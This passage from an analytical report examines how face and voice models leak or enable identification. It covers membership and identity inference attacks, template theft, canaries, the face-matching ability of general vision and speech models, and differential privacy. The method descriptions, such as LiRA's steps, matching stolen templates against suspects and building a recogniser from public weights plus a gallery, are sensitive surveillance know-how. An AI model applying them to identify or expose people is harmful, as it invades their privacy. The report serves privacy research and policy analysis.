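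Prabhakar and colleagues also prove that their scheme is secure against any practical attack, assuming that each block remains hard to guess even for someone who knows the earlier blocks. They leave measuring this for real faces to future work. The assumption is demanding because the first few blocks may already reveal whose face it is. The later blocks would then be hard to guess only to the extent that photographs of the same person differ.

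### What an irreversible embedding would still allow

Researchers have repeatedly turned embeddings from well-known face recognisers into faces that other recognisers match to the right person. Meta's witness in *Zellmer* said that nobody could reverse-engineer a face signature, which is wrong as a general claim about face embeddings.

These experiments do not show that an outsider could have reversed Facebook's signatures. The researchers had the templates and could run the recognisers as often as they liked. Facebook deleted its signatures immediately, so a thief would have found none to reverse. The thief would also have needed access to Facebook's recognition network, or a decoder that worked without it. Meta had the network and an enormous number of photographs, so it could probably have trained a decoder.

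As Facebook's tag suggestions show, an embedding can identify its owner without anyone rebuilding a face. A Snapper-FE record can too, because it has to match its owner's face to be useful. A thief who steals the record, including the hash keys, can run photographs of possible owners through the system and see which ones match. With 20 suspects and the error rates from Labeled Faces in the Wild, the thief would find the right person about nine times in ten, along with one false match on average. The scheme does make it harder to link two stolen databases, because it uses new random keys for each enrolment, so the same person's hashes differ between them.

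## Finding out whether a person was in the training data

A person may want to know whether a company trained a model on their photograph, even if no model ever reproduces it. Membership inference tries to determine whether a single example, such as one photograph or recording, was in the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tried it on classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, where membership alone reveals that someone was a patient.

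### Comparing models trained with and without an example

The simplest attack checks how well the model fits the example. Training improves the fit to training examples, so a confident correct answer suggests that the example was in the training data. But some examples, like the portrait of the nurse in uniform, are so easy that a model can label them confidently without having trained on them.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, correct for this with a likelihood-ratio attack:

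1. Train many reference models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the example and half without it.
2. Record each model's confidence p in the example's correct label and convert it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)). The converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the models trained with the example and another to the models trained without it.
4. Compute φ for the target model and compare the heights of the two curves at that point:

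Λ = (height of the "with" curve at φ) / (height of the "without" curve at φ).

5. Declare the example a member if Λ exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose φ for the portrait of the beekeeper in evening dress averages 3 in models trained with it and −2 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both groups. If the target model is 90% confident in "beekeeper", φ is 2.2 and Λ is about 43, so this confidence is about 43 times as likely if the portrait was in the training data as if it was not. For the nurse, the two curves nearly coincide, so Λ stays close to 1 whatever the model's output.

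*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA is still widely considered the best attack for keeping false accusations very rare. But it takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 reference models for most of their datasets, and *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) points out that an auditor examining a single deployed model usually cannot train any.

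### Why average accuracy misleads

The true positive rate is the share of people in the training data that an attack flags, and the false positive rate is the share of people outside the data that the attack flags. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first does real harm.

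Real attacks differ in the same way. On classifiers of small images, the simple attack was right about 60% of the time but identified no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The likelihood-ratio attack was right only slightly more often, 64% of the time, but identified 8.4% of members at the same false positive rate.

Low false positive rates matter most when members are rare. Suppose a psychiatric clinic trains a speech model on recordings of 1,000 patients in a city of a million people, and an attacker tests every resident. By Bayes' rule,

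odds of membership after a flag = odds before × (true positive rate / false positive rate).

The prior odds are 1 to 999. The last two rows below use the rates that Carlini and colleagues measured on small pictures at two thresholds.

| Attack | Patients flagged | Other residents flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time about both groups | 600 | 399,600 | 0.15% |
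| Catches 8.4% of members, false positive rate 0.1% | 84 | 999 | 8% |
| Catches 2.2% of members, false positive rate 0.001% | 22 | 10 | 69% |

The last attack misses 978 patients, yet it is the only one that exposes anybody with much confidence. Prior knowledge changes the result just as much. If an employer thinks an employee is as likely as not to be a patient, a flag from the second attack raises the probability from 50% to 99%.

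### From one photograph to a person

Most people care more about whether a company used any of their photographs than about whether it used a particular one. Identity inference means determining whether the training data included any data from a given person. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) developed a version for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions.

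To test whether an actress was in CLIP's training data, the attacker collects up to 30 photographs of her and a list of 1,000 names that includes hers. CLIP compares each photograph with captions such as "a photo of" followed by each name, and the attacker records the name that fits best. The name chosen for the most photographs wins. The attacker repeats the vote with 21 different caption wordings and concludes that she was in the training data if her name wins at least once.

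Hintersdorf and colleagues first attacked CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures. They found 144 people whose names appeared in fewer than 300 captions. The attack correctly identified more than 69% of them as being in the training data and produced no false positives. However, the test included only eight people who were not in the collection, because such people were hard to find. Zero errors in eight cases is consistent with a false positive rate as high as 31%.

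Their second experiment, which had better controls, used Conceptual Captions, a set of 2.8 million pictures with names already removed from the captions. The researchers used a face recogniser to find celebrities who rarely or never appeared in the set, added captioned photographs of 100 of them, and left out another 100. They trained 18 models, varying the number of photographs per person from 1 to 75. With 75 photographs per person, the attack correctly flagged over 95% of the people added and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.8% of those left out. It correctly flagged about two in three of the people added with 10 photographs each, and one in four with a single photograph.

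When this attack succeeds, it reveals that a person was in the training data and links their name to their face. It would miss anyone whose photographs were in the training data without a name.

The researchers argue that false accusations are very unlikely because a random guess picks the right name only once in 1,000, and the guess has to succeed for many photographs. That assumes the guesses are independent, but if CLIP associates a certain look with Italian names, it may choose the same Italian name for all 30 pictures of a woman it never trained on. The false accusation rate measured on the 100 people left out is better evidence than the calculation.

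### What newer studies found

Later work has made many high success rates look doubtful, because the members and non-members in the tests also differed in other ways. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues, 2025) examined a benchmark for vision-language models, which process images and text together. In one part of the benchmark, the non-members were photographs taken after the models' training. Given one member and one non-member, software that analyzed only the pictures, without using the models, scored the member higher 95% of the time. The researchers then built a vision-language model from public data and chose non-members that closely resembled the members. In this test, the leading attacks did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

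Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) found the same problem with audio in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*. They tested an attack on the model Audio Flamingo 3 using LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of people reading aloud. Given pairs of one training recording and one test recording, the attack ranked the training recording higher in 94% of them. A classifier that used only features such as pitch and loudness, without access to the model, did so in 99.8%. The attack's score fell to 52% on a collection whose training and test recordings were well matched.

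Dong and colleagues also found a weak signal, of 62% to 68%, in speeches from the European Parliament. The signal disappeared when they replaced the speakers with a synthetic voice reading the same words, and they concluded that the models had memorized particular voices saying particular things. I am not sure the experiment shows this, because a classifier without access to the models could also tell those recordings apart 67% of the time, and the synthetic voice would also have removed the differences that classifier relied on.

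Given these results, nobody should assume that identity inference would succeed as often on a modern chatbot as it does on CLIP. The results do not refute the CLIP findings, which came from pooling many photographs to test whether a person was in the training data.

Fine-tuned speech generators leak much more. In *Hearing the Whispers*, the tester gives the generator a clip of a person's voice with its transcript and has it read out the same words. A speaker recogniser then measures how similar the output is to the real voice. The match tends to be closer if the person was in the fine-tuning data. With three clips per person, the test ranked speakers in the data above other speakers in 84% to nearly 100% of comparisons. In one setting, it detected 85% of the speakers in the data at a false positive rate of 1%. But each experiment involved only 50 speakers, so the 1% rate is based on many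 recordings of a few people and could differ in a larger group.

The number of people in the training data also makes a large difference for face recognisers. In *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*, Öztürk and Marcel (2026) trained 180 face recognisers and tested whether the embeddings of a person's photographs cluster more tightly when that person was in the training data. The test requires at least two photographs of the person, but not their name. With 1,000 people in the training data, the best single measure of clustering separated training subjects from others almost perfectly. With 100,000, it ranked the training subject higher in only 64% to 73% of pairs of one training subject and one other person, and a combination of four measures did so in 68% to 80%.

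Öztürk and Marcel drew the training subjects and the strangers from the same collection. They calculate that using strangers photographed partly in profile would have added about 26 percentage points to the measured effect, more than the real effect of training on 100,000 people.

### Whether a positive result proves anything

Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that people could use their attack as evidence in court. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that no such attack can provide convincing evidence about a commercial model. The relevant false positive rate is the chance that the attack would flag a person's data if the company had trained the same model without that data. Researchers can measure this rate in a laboratory by training more models. Outsiders cannot measure it for a commercial model because they don't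 know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and could not afford to repeat the training even if they knew both.

Testing the model on other data is a poor substitute for testing a model trained without the person's data. A narrator could compare the model's results on her published audiobooks with its results on recordings she made after its release, but her microphone, her scripts and perhaps her voice will have changed. Even an accurate average over other people might be wrong for her if the model would imitate her voice well without having trained on it.

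Comparing a published text with drafts that were held back also does not show whether a model was trained on the text. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on none of her books would still assign the published name a higher probability, because publication put that name into reviews, fan sites and encyclopaedias that are also in the training data.

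The accused company can also reply that it trained on a similar record, not the one in question. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag records that were not in the training data but closely resemble one that was, and a company could demonstrate this to a jury to discredit an auditor. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) also concludes that a positive score cannot prove the use of one exact record. This matters little to someone asking whether a company used any photograph of her, since another picture from the same session also shows her. It could matter a great deal in the 2026 lawsuits over voices, where a company might have trained on a licensed copy of the same recording.

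### Canaries and coin tosses

Zhang and colleagues accept a few kinds of proof that data were used in training. One is extraction, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long passage word for word by chance. Similar reasoning applies to a near-exact copy of a photograph. Another kind of proof uses a canary, a random item that the owner adds to the data before publishing them.

Suppose a publisher adds a random nine-digit number to a web page. Later it ranks all the possible numbers by how well the model fits them. If the model never trained on the page, the true number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so

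false positive rate ≤ k / N,

where N is the number of possible canaries and k is the lowest rank that counts as a hit. There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so a place in the top 1,000 would happen by luck at most once in a million times. The publisher needs to know nothing about the rest of the training data. It only has to choose the number at random and make sure that nobody copies it elsewhere.

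*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes several kinds of canary for text and reports that some remain detectable after complete paraphrasing. For biometrics, a canary number in a portrait's caption can show that a company trained on the caption, but not that it trained on the face. Canaries also don't help with recordings that have been online for years.

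Randomised inclusion applies the same idea to ordinary data. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) made 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to include in training. They then repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, with the chosen documents swapped in. The model's developer had already published a training run on the same data without them, so the researchers had the comparison that Zhang and colleagues say outsiders lack.

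Even so, their main test caught only 3.8% of documents that the model had seen once, at a false positive rate of 1%. Refined versions caught up to 31%. Pooling documents worked much better. 13 pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at a false positive rate of 5%. It took 87 pairs when the reference model was an earlier published version of the same model, which an outsider could more realistically obtain.

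These were texts, but a narrator could use the same design for recordings. She would record two takes of each chapter, toss a coin to decide which to publish, and keep the other private. If a company never trained on her recordings, its model should fit the published take better in about half the chapters. The chance of it doing so in at least 10 of 13 chapters is 378/8,192, or 4.6%. A court would probably want stronger evidence, which more chapters could provide. She would need a score for how well the model fits each take, which a company may not offer.

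### One test for snoopers and claimants

The clinic's patients want these attacks to fail, while the narrator needs one to succeed. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) acknowledges in its ethics statement that better attacks can reveal who was in a sensitive dataset and can also help people investigate whether a company used their data. A defence against the first use also hinders the second. Differential privacy, for example, limits every membership test, whoever runs it.

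People who want to prove that a company used their data need a more accurate test than someone who would use the result against them. An employer who refuses to hire anyone flagged as a psychiatric patient can do harm with a test that is wrong a third of the time, and nobody will ask the employer for the test's false positive rate. A company accused of using someone's data will ask for that rate. A model can therefore leak enough to hurt people but too little for them to prove their case.

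### When an attack finds nothing

How much a negative result means depends on how many members the test would have caught. Suppose that there is a 50% chance that a company trained on a certain document, and the test by Banaei and colleagues does not flag it. That test misses 96.2% of members and clears 99% of non-members, so the probability falls only to

0.962 / (0.962 + 0.99) = 49%.

A negative result from the attack on CLIP would be more informative for somebody who, if included, would have 75 captioned photographs in a small training set, because the attack misses fewer than 5% of such people. By the same calculation, a negative result would lower a 50% probability that the person was in the training data to about 5%. For somebody who would have only one photograph in the set, it would lower that probability to 43%.

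A developer who reports that membership attacks failed should also report how often the same attacks caught known members. If an attack misses most of the canaries (test records that the developer planted in the training data), its failure to flag other records is poor evidence that those records are safe.

A failed attack also does not show that a model cannot recognise anyone. In Öztürk and Marcel's experiments, enlarging the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 people made it much harder to tell who was in it, but also made the models better at comparing the faces of people who were not. For one of the largest models, the error rate on pairs of these faces fell from 34% to 3%.

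## Recognising people who were never in the training data

Larger training sets make a face recogniser better at comparing strangers because the recogniser has to describe everyone in the training set with the same few hundred numbers. A network with a 512-number embedding can't use a separate feature for each of 100,000 people. It does better by learning features that differ between people but stay the same when the lighting, pose or expression changes, and then telling people apart by how these features combine.

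Suppose a network learned 20 yes-or-no traits from a few thousand faces, and each trait was independent of the others and present in half the population. There would be 2^20 possible combinations, about a million, so about one pair of strangers in a million would share all 20 traits. Most of these combinations would never have appeared in training, but the network could still distinguish them. Real features overlap and vary by degree, so real networks need many more of them.

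Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, tested two face recognisers, AdaFace and ArcFace, on 50,000 people who were not in either network's training data. They took the photographs from WebFace, a large collection of faces from the web. They split the people into five groups of 10,000 and compared every photograph in a group with every other, which gave about 1.25 billion pairs of different people per group. AdaFace found 99.3% of the pairs showing the same person at a false match rate of one in 10,000, and 98.3% at one in 100,000.

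A recogniser can learn without photographs of real people. In their benchmark of openly available models, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel included a network trained only on synthetic faces. It correctly classified 98.3% of pairs in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), compared with 99.8% for a network of the same design trained on real photographs. A model can therefore retain nothing about any training subject and still identify anyone who appears in a gallery of reference photographs.

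The ability also carries over to some unfamiliar cameras. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2026) tested EdgeFace, a small recogniser trained on colour photographs. EdgeFace matched colour photographs of 51 people with near-infrared pictures of the same people without error, but with thermal pictures it found only 30% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 1%.

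### Image models trained for other purposes

Developers can produce this ability without intending to. Sony and colleagues also tested 35 open general-purpose models, including CLIP and BLIP-2, which learn from pictures and text. Without any further training, they used the part of each model that processes images to compute embeddings of faces, then compared the embeddings by cosine similarity.

On the WebFace photographs, BLIP-2 found 50% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in 10,000, and 38% at one in 100,000. CLIP found 31% and 24% at the same rates. These results are far below AdaFace's, but random guessing would have found only 0.01% at the first rate. One plausible reason is that captions on the web often name the people in pictures, so features that distinguish one face from another help a model match pictures with captions.

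The researchers excluded people in AdaFace's and ArcFace's training data, but the general-purpose models, CLIP and BLIP-2, were trained on enormous collections of web pictures, which may include some of these celebrities.

Matching two images of the same person is much harder when they were taken decades apart. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025), the best general-purpose model matched only 21% of same-person pairs taken 40 years apart, at a false match rate of 1%.

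Independently trained models also arrange faces in similar ways. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, computed embeddings of the same photographs with two models and looked for the rotation W that best lined them up:

choose W to minimise ‖XW − Y‖², subject to WᵀW = I.

Each row of X is one photograph's embedding from the first model, and the corresponding row of Y is the same photograph's embedding from the second. The condition WᵀW = I makes W a rotation or a reflection, which preserves distances and angles and so cannot add information about identity. The researchers fitted W on 70% of the people and tested it on the rest.

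They tried this on frontal photographs of celebrities, using CLIP and ALIGN, another model trained to match pictures with captions. When one photograph's embedding came from CLIP and the other's from ALIGN, the rotation raised the share of genuine pairs found from 0.4% to 57%, at a false match rate of 1%. This agreement between two developers' models suggests that features for telling faces apart are a common by-product of learning from pictures. It also means that a thief may be able to compare stolen embeddings with those from a different model, if the thief has enough photographs processed by both models to fit the rotation.

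### Asking a chatbot whether two faces match

In the yes-or-no tests by Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, each dataset had 6,000 pairs of photographs. Half the pairs showed the same person, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best open vision-language model overall was Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Photographs compared | Qwen2-VL-7B | Specialised network |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 93.3% | 99.8% |
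| Frontal view and profile | 86.9% | 98.3% |
| Different poses | 75.3% | 92.1% |
| Different ages | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| About 30 years apart | 66.0% | 98.3% |

Larger models were not reliably better. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL correctly judged about 79% of pairs in LFW, compared with about 89% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

A smaller version of another model, LLaVA-1.5, scored exactly 50% on all five tests, probably because it gave the same answer every time. But when Sony and colleagues used embeddings from its image encoder, they correctly matched 63% of genuine pairs in LFW at a false match rate of one in 10,000. An auditor who only asked LLaVA questions would conclude that it could not match faces, but anyone with the weights could use its encoder to match them.

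Newer models give better answers. In *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026) asked the best four of 15 open models to score the similarity of 200,000 pairs from LFW between 0 and 1. The equal error rate, measured at the threshold where a system wrongly matches strangers as often as it misses genuine pairs, was 1.3% for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 1.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen2-VL-7B had been wrong about 6.7% of pairs in the earlier benchmark, although that used different pairs, more tightly cropped pictures and a different question.

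Gemma still missed many genuine pairs at strict thresholds (7% at a false match rate of one in 1,000 and 21% at one in 10,000). The models mostly gave scores in steps of 0.05, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. Estrada-Real and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the misses.

The study also reports that Gemma had a lower equal error rate than three specialised networks, the best of which reached 5.6%. I doubt this comparison is fair. The specialised networks missed about 6% of genuine pairs at both strict thresholds, whereas AdaFace missed less than 1% of LFW pairs in the tests by Sony and colleagues. Their miss rate also barely changed between the two thresholds, which suggests another problem, such as software that cropped the wrong face in some photographs.

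LFW consists of news photographs that have been online for years, so models may have trained on them. The infrared tests are better evidence about strangers because their pictures come from research collections and mostly do not show celebrities. On the collection of 51 people, Qwen3-VL-8B had an equal error rate of 2.9% and found 86% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 1%. However, these pictures came from only three sessions, so some pairs may show the same clothes and hairstyle. On another collection, with 725 people, the equal error rate was also 2.9%, but the model found only 35% of genuine pairs at the same false match rate. Adding example pairs to the prompt made near-infrared matching worse.

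Less is known about commercial chatbots, partly because dataset licences kept them out of the benchmark by Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel. In *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison*, Sony, Jain and Ross (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 10,000 difficult face pairs, many with extreme pose differences, along with the decisions of specialised recognisers. Even with this help, GPT-4o accepted only 75% of genuine pairs, those showing the same person. Gemini accepted 96%, but also accepted 6% of pairs showing different people. A commercial face recognition product accepted 99.7% of genuine pairs and rejected every pair showing different people. Both chatbots are now old, and their successors may do much better.

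Chatbots can also compare other parts of the body. *Balancing Foundation Models and Trait-Specific Learning for Forehead-Crease Recognition* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on forehead creases and found them less accurate than specialised systems.

### What these figures mean in a search

An accuracy of 93.3% on 6,000 pairs means 403 wrong answers. If half of these were false matches, the false match rate would be 6.7%, and a search among 1,000 employees for someone who was not there would return 67 people on average. If all 403 were misses, the same search might return nobody. The accuracy figure is consistent with both cases, and the searcher cannot raise a threshold to reduce false matches because the answers are only yes or no. The specialised network made about ten errors. If half of those were false matches, the same search would return one or two people on average, and a higher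 threshold could reduce that number.

Tests at a fixed false match rate are more informative. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) ran such tests on IJB-C, a benchmark that averages about 20 photographs and video frames per template. They averaged the scores of all image pairs in each comparison. The table below combines their results with those of Sony and colleagues and of Estrada-Real and colleagues. It shows how often each model would find a person who is in the gallery if the searcher accepts an average of one false match per search.

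| People in the gallery | Qwen2-VL-7B on IJB-C | Gemma 4 31B on LFW | BLIP-2 embeddings on WebFace | AdaFace on WebFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| 1,000 | 26% | 93% | not reported | not reported |
| 10,000 | not reported | 79% | 50% | 99% |
| 100,000 | not reported | not reported | 38% | 98% |

The photographs differ in difficulty, so the columns can't be used to rank the models. But even BLIP-2's embeddings would help someone search a town's worth of faces if they were willing to check one wrong candidate per search.

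Chatbots are also slow at this. Öztürk and colleagues needed about 20 days on a high-end Nvidia chip to run 10,000 comparisons with each model, because each comparison involved many pairs of images. Embeddings avoid most of that computation, since the searcher computes one per photograph and then only compares lists of numbers. A searcher could use embeddings to make a shortlist and ask a chatbot about the last few candidates.

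False matches are more common in some groups than in others. Öztürk and colleagues also tested the models on RFW, a harder benchmark that divides people into African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian groups. The most accurate model on RFW was FaceLLM-8B, a vision-language model adapted to faces. With the same threshold for everyone, it wrongly matched about 60% of pairs of strangers in the worst-affected group and 13% in the least affected. All eight models with usable scores had their highest equal error rate for the African group, but on IJB-C, five of the eight had their highest rate for the Caucasian group.

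### Recognising a face, a celebrity or a jacket

A model can correctly match two photographs of a person without comparing the faces, because two news pictures from the same press conference may share a curtain, a tie and the person standing behind. Sony and colleagues varied how much of each LFW photograph the models were given. As the crop widened from the face alone to the full picture, the share of same-person pairs that OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, matched rose from 65% to 82% at a false match rate of one in 10,000. The share for AdaFace, which was trained on tightly cropped faces, fell from 99% to 77%.

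The extra 17 points for OpenCLIP may come from hair and ears, or from clothes and background, which are not part of the person. The 65% is therefore the safer estimate of how well OpenCLIP matches faces. Estrada-Real and colleagues gave their models uncropped photographs and told them to ignore clothing and background, but this does not show that the models did so.

A model can also match faces better when the people are famous. Sony and colleagues asked GPT-4o about 200 pairs of images from LFW, half of which AdaFace had judged wrongly. When they asked only whether the two images showed the same person, GPT-4o was right every time. But many people in LFW are public figures, so GPT-4o may have named each face separately and compared the names, which would not work on private individuals. When the researchers told it AdaFace's verdict and asked for an explanation, GPT-4o was right about only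 116 pairs, because it usually justified AdaFace's wrong verdicts.

Some benchmarks combine these abilities in one score. *FaceLLM* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) reports results on FaceXBench, a multiple-choice test whose "face recognition" category includes both matching faces and identifying celebrities. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 70% in this category, GPT-4o 56% and people 66%. These scores don't show how well either model would match two photographs of a stranger.

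A model's explanation does not reliably show how it matched two photographs. Sony, Jain and Ross found that chatbots often justify correct answers with features that are not visible. In one example, GPT-4o cited similar ears and a similar hairline when comparing a profile with a frontal view, although neither feature could be checked in those images. A better test would use tightly cropped photographs with no readable text, taken on different days, of people who are not public figures.

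How long a person remains recognisable depends on the features used to recognise them. A shop that recognises a customer by their jacket cannot link a later visit if the customer has changed clothes, but a face can link visits years apart.

### Voices

General-purpose speech models also learn to distinguish speakers, even though they aren't trained to identify them. Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM learn to predict hidden parts of unlabelled recordings, and OpenAI's Whisper learns to transcribe speech. Information about the voice probably helps a model recognise words, because the same vowel sounds different when a child says it than when a man with a deep voice does.

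Information about who is speaking is strongest in the earlier layers. *VARAN* (2025) cites evidence that the early and middle layers of WavLM matter most for recognising speakers. *Investigating self-supervised features for expressive, multilingual voice conversion* (2025) describes a system that makes one person's speech sound like another's. The researchers took features from layers 8 to 12 of a 12-layer WavLM to get the words without the original voice, reasoning that the first layers hold most of the information about the speaker.

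*VIPBench* (2026) compared these four general models and a fifth, XLS-R, with six specialised speaker models. It measured how closely the similarity between two recordings' embeddings tracked listeners' judgements of whether the recordings came from the same person. On average, the specialised models' correlation with those judgements was 0.15 higher than that of the self-supervised models (all the general ones except Whisper).

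The specialised models had trained on VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech that included 26 of the benchmark's 100 speakers. If their lead in agreement with listeners came from remembering those speakers, it should have shrunk on pairs where neither speaker was in VoxCeleb. It did not shrink, and was 0.17 on those pairs. This suggests that what specialised models learn about voices also applies to people who were not in their training data. But listeners also make mistakes about unfamiliar voices, so agreement with them does not show how often the models are wrong.

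*Evaluating Self-Supervised Speech Models via Text-Based LLMS* (2025) found that embeddings from a language model processing speech separated speakers better than two baseline systems. The test had only 20 speakers, so it is weak evidence of how well the embeddings would identify someone in a large gallery.

### From general features to a recogniser

The simplest recogniser needs only a gallery and a downloaded general-purpose model. The searcher compares the model's embeddings without further training, as in the tests of BLIP-2. For speech, the searcher also has to choose a layer of the model and average its output over the length of the recording.

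Adding a small trained network usually improves the results. *Manifold-Constrained Residual Adaptation with Frame-Adaptive Layer Aggregation for Speaker Verification* (2026) keeps WavLM's weights fixed and trains additional components to turn its output into a speaker embedding of 192 numbers. *Rethinking Leveraging Pre-Trained Multi-Layer Representations for Speaker Verification* (2025) proposes a lightweight way to combine WavLM's layers for the same purpose. But in *Short-Segment Speaker Verification with Pre-trained Models and Multi-Resolution Encoder* (2025), a system using only general features was no better on short recordings than an earlier specialised one.

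The third option is fine-tuning. FaceLLM began as InternVL3, an open vision-language model. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel had ChatGPT write answers to questions about 10,954 face photographs, covering features such as expression, skin texture and facial structure, and trained InternVL3 on 87,632 question-and-answer pairs. They left the image encoder unchanged and adjusted only the language part, using low-rank adaptation. This method keeps each table of weights W and adds a correction:

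new weights = W + (α / r) · AB.

A and B are narrow tables of trainable numbers, r is their width (8 in this case), and α sets the size of the correction. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000, the method trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

The training data contained no names or other labels showing which photographs were of the same person. Even so, accuracy on LFW rose from 87.9% for the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3 to 90.7% for the matching FaceLLM. On pairs of photographs taken about 30 years apart, accuracy rose only from 52.3% to 53.4%, which is close to guessing.

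Photographs sorted by person seem to help much more than descriptions. Marshalkin's add-on for an age estimator, trained on such photographs, eliminated most of the misses on LFW. The two experiments used different starting models and measures, but the difference makes sense because sorted photographs teach a model what distinguishes one person from another, while descriptions teach it to describe faces. Collections of sorted photographs are easy to find online, so a lack of training data would not stop many people.

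### Whether training and identifying are still separate

The Texas exemption treats training a model and identifying a person as separate acts. The results for strangers can be used to argue that they are not. Training on many faces or voices tends to produce features that distinguish people, even when the developer has another purpose. Anyone with the weights and a gallery can use these features to identify people, including those the developer had no data about. On this view, the developer has done most of what identification requires before anyone runs a search.

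Some general-purpose models are so inaccurate that a developer could reasonably call them a poor way to identify anyone. Öztürk and colleagues found equal error rates above 30% on IJB-C for two of their models. But this argument has become weaker as models have improved, and its strength depends on the gallery. People still check photo ID by eye, even though *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad* puts average human accuracy at matching unfamiliar faces at 60% to 90% in laboratory tests. A model with low accuracy can also mistake one person for another.

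As with the age estimators, the added risk seems small for most searches, because specialised recognisers are free and better. However, general models can improve those recognisers' results. When Sony and colleagues combined AdaFace's scores with BLIP-2's, the share of genuine pairs found on IJB-C at a false match rate of one in a million rose from 73% to 86%. ArcFace alone found 83%, and adding BLIP-2 raised this to 86% too, so someone using the better recogniser gained only about three percentage points.

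Without a gallery, a model can be used to name almost nobody. This protects people who have no labelled photographs or recordings anywhere, but it offers much less protection to anyone with a profile picture or a page on an employer's website. A shop that only wants to link visits by the same person can use its own camera footage as the gallery.

The strongest reply is that whoever later uses the model is responsible for the identifying, not the developer. We do not usually say that a camera maker has stalked someone when a customer uses its camera to do so. The same reasoning is the main argument for a purpose test. But this reply accepts that the model can be used to identify people, so a developer who relies on it cannot also promise that the model cannot be used this way.

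## What differential privacy can certify

Differential privacy may let a developer promise something to the people in a model's training data, even if the developer cannot promise that the model is unable to recognise people. It mathematically limits how much one record, or one person's records, can change what a training procedure produces. The limit is proven to hold against every attack, while extraction and membership tests cover only the attacks that somebody has tried.

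### The definition

Imagine that a company could train a model twice, once on a dataset D and once on D′, which is the same except that Mary's photograph is missing. Training involves chance, so each dataset can lead to many different models. The training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ,

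and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, no result can be more than e = 2.7 times as likely with Mary's photograph as without it. The second number, δ, allows for a small chance that this limit fails. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, prefer a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records. A larger δ would permit absurd procedures, such as publishing one record picked at random.

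The limit on membership tests follows directly. Let S be all the models for which a test would answer "Mary's photograph was in the training data". The probability on the left is then the test's true positive rate, and the one on the right is its false positive rate:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

With ε = 1, a false positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ, the test can detect at most 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%, of members. This limit holds even if the attacker has the weights and knows every other photograph in the training data. It also applies to each photograph separately, which suits the EDPB's requirement that the risk be insignificant "for any data subject".

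By Bayes' rule, a positive test multiplies the odds that someone was in the data by at most e^ε, again ignoring δ. An employer who thinks an employee has a 50% chance of being in a clinic's data could become at most 73% sure at ε = 1. ε would have to be at most 0.08 to keep the employer below 52%, the example of a complete guarantee given at the start of this report.

The guarantee still holds whatever anyone does to the model later, as long as they do not use the original data again. A buyer can fine-tune the model, attach a decoder or combine it with other data without learning more about Mary's photograph than the limit allows. But privacy losses add up when a company reuses the data. If firm A trains a new captioning model on the same selfies every year at ε = 1, the simplest calculation gives a total of ε = 10 after ten years. In *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, Dwork (2011) calls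 the choice of ε "a social question", partly because people's data go into many databases over a lifetime.

### Clipped gradients and added noise

Abadi and colleagues changed ordinary training so that it meets this definition. Their method repeats five steps:

1. Pick a random batch of photographs, giving each the same small chance of selection.
2. Compute a gradient for each photograph, which is a list of numbers showing how a change in each weight would affect the model's error on it.
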